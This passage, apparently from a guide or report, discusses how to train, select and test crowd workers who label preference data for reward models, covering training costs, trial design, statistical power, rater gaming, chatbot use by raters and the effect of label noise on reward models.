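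Guild workers gave each other more direct advice, but some distrusted the people who gave it. One suspected that reviewers were harsh to show that they deserved their own level. Guilds also need time, because the default design reviews one task in ten and moves workers up or down based on the average of their last ten reviews. Ten reviews take 100 tasks, and the average guild worker did 87 in the two weeks. The design also charges workers 10% of their earnings for the reviews, or $1.50 an hour for someone earning $15. A manager should not pass that cost on to people who may leave before they can benefit.

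Chiang and colleagues tried a much lighter method, a browser extension that lets MTurk workers leave each other tips of up to 100 characters and vote on which ones are useful. They recruited 90 novices to transcribe three short audio clips. A third of the novices saw highly rated tips, a third saw random tips and the rest saw none. Among the 77 who finished, those with highly rated tips took 184 seconds per clip on average, compared with 263 seconds without tips and 284 seconds with random ones. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.09).

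At the $0.60 paid per clip, the faster times raise earnings from about $8.20 to $11.70 an hour, so the workers had a good reason to follow the advice. The result for random tips suggests that someone has to select the advice before it is worth reading. But speed is a doubtful benefit for preference labels. Workers paid by the label could use the same system to spread the tip that the longer answer usually wins, and might vote it to the top because it saves time. A project that adopts peer tips should have a reviewer approve each one, and should check accuracy as well as speed.

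### Whether crowd workers change over months

Teaching workers is only worthwhile if they would not have improved anyway. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) studied three to nine months of data on MTurk workers who described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's questions and answers. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy barely changed.

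| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The checkers became about 25% faster but not noticeably more accurate, so practice alone doesn't seem to improve accuracy. The researchers judged accuracy by other workers' majority votes, so these figures wouldn't show habits that most workers shared.

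The writers' work became more repetitive. The share of two-word phrases that were unique within neighbouring tasks fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. A few people submitted sentences so general that they fitted almost any picture. These were still correct, so accuracy scores would not have shown the problem. In adversarial testing, a manager who tracks only success rates could miss the same decline in variety.

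Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers adjust their effort to the standard required. They recruited 1,134 people to check image descriptions and rated each worker on their last 30 gold items. Some had to keep a rating of at least 96% and others at least 70%. Only half of the workers could see their rating and the pass mark. Average ratings were between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four groups, and neither the pass mark nor its visibility made a significant difference.

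The visible 96% mark did change who stayed. Of the 267 people who faced it, 200 stopped working after falling below it. Many of them were probably good workers. The mark allowed only one mistake in 30 items, and someone who is right 94% of the time, the average in a pilot, would have about a 54% chance of being below it at any given moment. A manager who sets such a standard to encourage people may instead drive typical workers away.

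This experiment is fair evidence that scores alone don't teach much, but it provides little evidence about explained corrections, because nobody received them. The gold items were also very easy. One asked whether a picture of a woman in a white dress showed a tall sailboat. Most people were already near 94%, so they had little left to learn, and the Cochrane review found that feedback has the least effect when people already perform well.

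Steady quality makes early selection more practical. Hata and colleagues used workers' accuracy on their first five question-writing tasks to predict their accuracy on the last tenth of their work. The average error was 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when assuming that everyone was average. Each task contained 14 questions with answers, so the prediction used 70 pieces of work. The researchers tested it only on people who completed at least 200 tasks. The result doesn't contradict the estimate that it takes about 200 gold items to separate raters with 70% and 80% accuracy, since that calculation limits both kinds of error to 5%.

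### What training costs

Nangia and colleagues reported that questions cost $1.75 each at baseline and $3.76 with expert feedback. The difference of $2.01 per question comes to about $3,180 over 1,580 questions. This is a fixed training cost, because each new question cost $1.75 again once workers had finished training. If the same workers had written ten times as many questions, training would have added about $0.20 to the cost of each.

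A better comparison is the cost per useful question, meaning one where everyone agreed on the answer and RoBERTa got it wrong. About 5.6 of every 100 questions were useful at baseline, compared with 8.5 in the expert group.

| Group | Questions written | Cost per question | Cost per useful question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Any number | $1.75 | $31 |
| Expert feedback | 1,580 | $3.76 | $44 |
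| Expert feedback | 3,500 | $2.66 | $31 |
| Expert feedback | 15,800 | $1.95 | $23 |

At the scale of the trial, training therefore made useful questions more expensive. It would have broken even at about 3,500 questions, or about 4,300 if the experts' time is included. These figures are based on the assumption that training caused the whole improvement, although repeated selection may have produced much of it.

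Each worker who qualified for the final round had earned about $120 over six to seven hours. Of that, $27 was for the tutorial and bonuses, and the other $93 was for about 53 practice questions, which the researchers left out of the final dataset. A project that can use the best of its practice questions in its dataset will recover part of this money.

Workers may leave before the $120 is spread over many questions. At the rate the researchers assumed, a writer produces eight to ten questions an hour. If 30 trained writers shared 15,800 questions, each would need about 60 hours, or two weeks at the median of 29 paid hours a week in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. A writer who leaves after one eight-hour day will have written about 70 questions, so the $120 adds roughly $1.70 to the cost of each.

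Using other workers as reviewers didn't save money. The crowd group's questions cost $5 each because the project paid about $85 per qualified worker for peer assessments. Those assessments were also less reliable than the experts'.

### When to teach, select or simplify

Short feedback costs far less than a training programme like this one. Suppose a labeller earns $15 an hour and judges 25 pairs an hour, so each label costs $0.60. Feedback takes one paid hour of the labeller's time for reading and practice, plus half an hour of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour, for a total of $35. If accuracy then rises by two percentage points, as in the face experiment, a labeller who stays another two days and judges 400 pairs will get 8 more right, at about $4.40 per extra correct label. Over 1,000 pairs, that cost falls to $1.75.

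At these prices, the five-point gain in agreement that OpenAI got from using three labels per pair instead of one would cost about $24 per additional match. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in cost is large enough to suggest that an hour of feedback that works can be worth paying for even on a short project. The bigger risk is that the feedback does nothing or makes the labels worse, as it did in more than a third of Kluger and DeNisi's cases.

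Teaching makes the most sense when many raters make the same mistake about a rule that experts agree on and that will soon come up again. One explanation can then correct the mistake for the whole team, while selection helps little because the applicants who pass will make it too.

Selection is better when raters differ widely. Suppose half of a project's applicants are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%. A test of 20 gold items with a pass mark of 16 raises the average accuracy of those admitted from 75% to about 88%. That gain is much larger than the two points associated with feedback in the face experiment. But if the two halves are right 80% and 70% of the time, a pass mark of 15 raises the average only from 75% to about 77%, so a short test helps little in choosing among decent raters. The test should also use items with clear answers, since a test on matters of taste would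 simply remove people who disagree with the manager.

Simplifying the task makes more sense as turnover rises, because the manager has to teach every newcomer but only has to rewrite a confusing task once. Suppose a project has 50 places and a difficult rule takes half an hour to explain. At $15 an hour, teaching one full team costs $375 in wages. If an expert paid $40 an hour needs 40 hours to redesign the task so that the rule needs no explanation, the redesign costs $1,600, slightly more than teaching four teams. Over a year, the redesign is cheaper if workers stay for less than about 12 weeks on average, but the explanation is much cheaper if they stay for the whole year.

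Besides high turnover, repeated mistakes can be a reason to simplify a task. If careful raters keep failing on the same kind of item after an explanation, the task is probably too hard for them. The manager can split a vague criterion into separate questions, as with the psychiatrists' item on disclaimers and overstepping, or send claims about drug doses to a pharmacist. But some simplifications change what the labels mean. A labeller can learn very quickly to count how many instructions each answer follows, but if the developer wanted to know which answer people would rather receive, it can't learn that from those counts.

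## Testing whether feedback improved the work

If scores rise after a manager starts giving feedback, the feedback may not be the reason. Raters may have improved with practice, weak ones may have left, or the new items may have been easier. To rule these out, the manager needs a similar group of raters who do the same work over the same weeks without the feedback.

### Running a fair trial

Suppose a vendor has 200 preference labellers and wants to know whether explained corrections make their choices more accurate. Before the trial, the manager writes down the main measure, such as accuracy on new pairs with agreed answers, and the smallest gain that would justify the cost. All 200 labellers take a first test. The manager ranks them by score, then goes down the list two at a time, tossing a coin to decide which of the two gets the corrections.

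The manager has to randomise labellers rather than labels, because what someone learns from one correction affects their later choices. If the two groups share a chat room, labellers who receive feedback will pass advice to the comparison group, so the manager should give each group its own room. The comparison group should get as much extra paid time as the feedback group, perhaps to reread the guideline. Otherwise, any gain might come from the extra time rather than the corrections.

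Many projects introduce feedback and selection together, as in the trial with question writers, which makes their effects impossible to separate. A two-by-two design solves this by assigning applicants at random to four groups: feedback, a pass mark, both or neither. Suppose half the applicants are right 90% of the time and half 60%, the pass mark is 16 out of 20 gold items, and feedback then adds one point to the strong labellers' accuracy and three to the weak ones'. The four groups would have these average accuracies:

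| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone admitted | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| Only those who pass | 88.5% | 89.6% |

Comparing only "neither" with "both" would show a gain of 14.6 points, although feedback adds only one or two. The table also shows that feedback adds less once the weak applicants have gone, but that difference is hard to confirm because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many workers as detecting an average effect of the same size. A cheaper option is to admit everyone during the trial and calculate afterwards whom the pass mark would have removed. This misses any extra effort that people make because they face a pass mark.

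The experts who score the final test shouldn't know which group a labeller was in or whether a label came from before or after the feedback. None of the test pairs should have appeared in the feedback. Some should involve rules the feedback explained, and others rules it never mentioned. If accuracy falls on pairs involving the unmentioned rules, labellers may be concentrating on the corrected rules and neglecting the others.

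The manager also has to count the people who quit, because the group's average will rise if mostly weak labellers dislike the corrections and leave. Paying people who quit to take the final test avoids most of this bias. The results should include each person under their original group and show how many people left each group.

A second test one or two weeks later, again on new pairs, shows whether the improvement lasted. On a six-week contract, that leaves time to act on the result.

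### Regression to the mean

Managers often give feedback to the people with the lowest scores, but low scores tend to rise anyway. Suppose 100 raters each have a 75% chance of getting any item right, and each takes a test of 20 gold items. By chance, about ten of them will get 12 or fewer right, and those ten will average about 57%. If the manager coaches them and the coaching has no effect, they will still average about 75% on 20 new items, an apparent gain of 18 points.

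The best scorers will seem to get worse. About nine raters will get at least 18 items right, averaging about 92%, and they will also average 75% on the next test. A manager who praised them might conclude that praise makes people careless.

Real raters do differ, so low scorers won't return all the way to the average. The expected score on a second test is:

expected score = group average + r × (first score − group average)

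Here r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between raters. If raters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of five points, r is about 0.21 on a 20-item test. A rater who scores 55% in a group that averages 75% can therefore expect about 71% next time without any help.

Coaching only a random half of the low scorers solves this problem. If the coached half rises to 77% and the other half to 75%, the coaching raised scores by two percentage points. The study of 20 app testers may have had the same problem, since much of the feedback group's gain came from one person who started with a very low score.

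### Conformity

Agreement between labellers can improve while their labels become less informative. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a detailed answer and 40% prefer a brief one, and both answers are sound. Two labellers picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If labellers get feedback that choosing the brief answer is a mistake until they all choose the detailed one, agreement rises to 100%, but the developer can no longer tell from the labels that 40% preferred the brief answer.

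The reward model changes too. With the original 60–40 labels, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the detailed answer's reward 0.41 above the other answer's, because ln(0.6/0.4) is 0.41. With unanimous labels, no finite gap fits perfectly, so training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it. The language model then learns a mild majority preference as a firm rule.

Partial conformity is harder to notice. If the split moves from 60/40 to 75/25, agreement rises from 52% to 62.5%, which could easily be mistaken for better work. The final test should therefore include some pairs on which experts legitimately disagree, and the manager should analyse them separately. Useful feedback raises accuracy on the clear pairs and leaves the split on the contested pairs close to that in the comparison group. If the developer has announced a policy on the contested point, however, it wants labellers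 to converge.

### Too few workers

Most teams are too small to detect the gains that feedback is likely to produce. Suppose a manager wants to detect a rise in accuracy from 75% to 78%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if feedback does nothing (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size (the power). If all labels are independent, the usual formula for the number of labels per group is:

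n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.78 × 0.22) / (0.78 − 0.75)² ≈ 3,130

Labels from the same person aren't independent, because a careful labeller is careful on many pairs. If each worker gives m labels and the correlation between one worker's labels is ρ (rho), the manager has to multiply the number of labels needed under independence by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With 100 labels per worker and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98, so each group needs about 9,300 labels, or 93 workers.

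Even a correlation of 0.02 means that workers' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about six points. If the standard deviation is ten points, the correlation is about 0.05 and each group needs nearly 200 workers. Collecting more labels from each worker doesn't help much. At a correlation of 0.02, collecting 1,000 labels per worker instead of 100 would only reduce the number of workers needed from 93 to 66.

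Testing workers before the feedback helps more, because the manager can then adjust for existing differences between them. If everyone labels 100 test pairs beforehand and their skill is otherwise steady, about 51 workers per group would be enough.

With ten workers per group and no test before the feedback, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain is about nine points or more. A null result from such a trial is almost no evidence about whether feedback works. Small teams can repeat the trial on several projects and pool the results. They should also compare one score per worker rather than treat each label as a separate observation.

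### Signs of gaming and drift

Raters who have memorised the gold items will do better on old items but not on new ones. Suppose the feedback group scores 92% on gold items that have been in use for a month and 76% on items added this week, while the comparison group scores 76% on both. The 16-point gap is probably due to memorisation. Very fast answers to old items also suggest memorisation, and newcomers who do well only on old items may have got the answers from colleagues.

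Raters may also learn to please a particular reviewer. Their agreement with that reviewer might rise from 75% to 85%, for example, while their agreement with an expert who gave them no feedback stays at 75%. Someone other than that reviewer should therefore give the final scores.

Written reasons are a poor way to find out whether someone is only copying the reviewer's taste, because people can explain choices they didn't make. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people on Prolific choose between AI answers and explain their choices. On some trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some gave specific reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected.

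Changes to the guideline usually cause a sudden shift in the labels of both groups. If feedback starts in the same week, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects. To measure the effect of a guideline change separately, the manager can randomly give labellers the old or new version and have them label the same items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used a similar design. It randomly assigned 165 American crowd workers to one of 15 labelling tasks, including one that used a revised version of another task's guideline. Each task had only about 11 people, too few to detect a small effect.

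Labellers can also drift gradually as they reinterpret a rule. Having them relabel some old items each month will reveal this, as long as they don't remember the items.

### Raters who use chatbots

A rater who passes the task to a chatbot can make feedback look successful. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific in 2025 and flagged about 9% for submitting text they were unlikely to have typed. The flagged participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

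The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly users, with records of 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 21 people accounted for 64% of these ChatGPT-assisted submissions.

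About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, so preference labels can be affected too. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions they reviewed, and workers were paid in all 60 cases where the instructions clearly banned AI. The true rate could be higher than 1%, because 76.5% of these workers also used other chatbots, whose histories Sehgal and colleagues didn't collect. But Sehgal and colleagues deliberately recruited regular ChatGPT users, which could have raised the rate they found.

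Even a few labellers who use a chatbot heavily can distort a small trial. If the feedback group of 93 has three more such labellers than the comparison group, and the chatbot raises their accuracy from 75% to 95%, the feedback group's average rises by about 0.6 points, a fifth of the three-point gain in the earlier calculation.

Rates of chatbot use may be far higher on other platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms in 2025 and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk, mostly for copying questions and pasting in answers. They had no independent proof of who had used a chatbot, and the survey included written answers, which are easier to hand to a chatbot than to type. Neither study covered people who label for vendors.

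Speed is a less reliable sign of chatbot use than many researchers think. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, and 28 of the 44 who had seen chatbot use in their data named unusually fast work as a sign. But the participants flagged by Xu and Malkin took a median of 607 seconds, against 372 for the others, though the difference could be due to chance. The flagged participants also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67% correct, against 91%), perhaps because they used the chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest.

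Blocking copy and paste can cause other problems. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, 29% of participants gave irrelevant answers or replied "yes" or "no" to open questions. For preference labels, the manager can also look for pairs on which experts agree but popular chatbots choose the wrong answer. On 20 such pairs, a labeller who is right 75% of the time would get about 15 right, while one who copies a chatbot would get close to none. These pairs may be hard for people too, so the manager should compare each labeller with the rest of the team.

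Ordinary gold items can distinguish labellers who copy a chatbot's answers from those who sabotage the work. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor said they sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. On 20 easy pairs, a labeller choosing at random would get about ten right, one deliberately picking the worse answer would get almost none, and one copying a chatbot would probably get most.

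Feedback may push people towards chatbots. In HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("'Inbreeding' in artificial intelligence"), a summary of interviews by New Scientist, a worker called Carol says she was terrified of losing her income. She first used a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines, and later put everything through it. So a manager who sends stern messages about guideline errors should watch for a rise in chatbot use in the feedback group.

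Managers may also have good reason not to explain their suspicions. Cox describes written instructions for reviewers on OpenAI projects not to reveal why they suspect a worker of using AI, because workers could then hide it better. The instructions also ban detection software as unreliable and require reviewers to judge the overall pattern. But a wrongly suspected worker can't respond to evidence they haven't seen, so a second reviewer should check suspected cases before anyone loses work.

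### Whether better labels make better models

Even if feedback makes labels more accurate, the developer benefits only if the model improves. In the most direct experiments, researchers deliberately corrupt some of the labels in a dataset and train a reward model on it. Wu did this with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when 25% of the labels were random. About half of the random labels would have been right by chance, so this was roughly equivalent to reversing 12% or 13% of the labels.

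If the effect is proportional, these results imply that a three-point gain in label accuracy would improve the reward model's accuracy by 0.3 to 1 point. This estimate is rough because both experiments added errors to existing data rather than removing errors that people had made.

Wrong labels can also do damage that accuracy doesn't show. Wu found that the average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for a small model and about 33% for a larger one. The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Real labellers probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so experiments with random errors may understate the harm. Experts also disagree most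 about close pairs, and corrections to them are the least reliable.

To see how this affects the answers users get, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 requests and let each reward model pick the best. The benefit over choosing at random shrank as more labels were reversed, and disappeared when half were. But the damaged reward models still gave higher scores when they had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement. Another reward model, trained on the original labels, judged the answers, and it made errors too. The experiment also selected among finished answers and didn't train a language model on the rewards.

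*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) lists estimates that 15% to 42% of labels in open preference datasets are wrong, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the figure for HH-RLHF at 39%. That is close to the 37% of cases in which Anthropic's researchers and workers disagreed, so some of the labels counted as wrong may reflect legitimate disagreement. *Two Minds Better Than One* also reports that a reward model trained on a more reliable subset of HH-RLHF can produce a better language model. This supports removing doubtful labels, but doesn't show that coaching the labellers would have the same effect.

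Metcalf and colleagues tested trained behaviour more directly, in experiments with simulated bodies. They compared the crowd's labels with perfect ones calculated from the task's scoring rule. Late in training, the figure that learned to stand from perfect labels earned 96% of the score of a figure trained directly on that rule. The one trained on the crowd's labels earned 61%. But after the first round, when both had learned from the same pairs, the crowd's labels produced better results on all three tasks. Labels that match the scoring rule more closely therefore don't help at every stage of training.

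Labellers who disagree with the scoring rule may not be careless. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that people's choices contradicted the programmed reward in 55% to 60% of cases on tasks with a simulated robot hand. Random choices would contradict it about half the time, so people may have been judging something that the reward didn't measure.

Reward-model accuracy isn't a reliable guide to later behaviour either. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested a method that learns how strongly people prefer an option, as well as which option they prefer. On simulated movement tasks, the method barely changed the reward model's accuracy, but the agents trained with it performed better. The researchers suspect that its rewards gave the agents more useful guidance.

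To test whether feedback improved the model, a developer can train two reward models on equal numbers of labels, one from the feedback group and one from the comparison group. Both reward models then score many answers to the same new requests, and judges compare the top-scoring answers without knowing which reward model selected them. About 780 independent comparisons would be needed to detect a 55% win rate for the feedback group, and about 4,900 to detect 52%. The developer should also repeat the training several times, because two reward models can differ by chance even when trained on the same labels.
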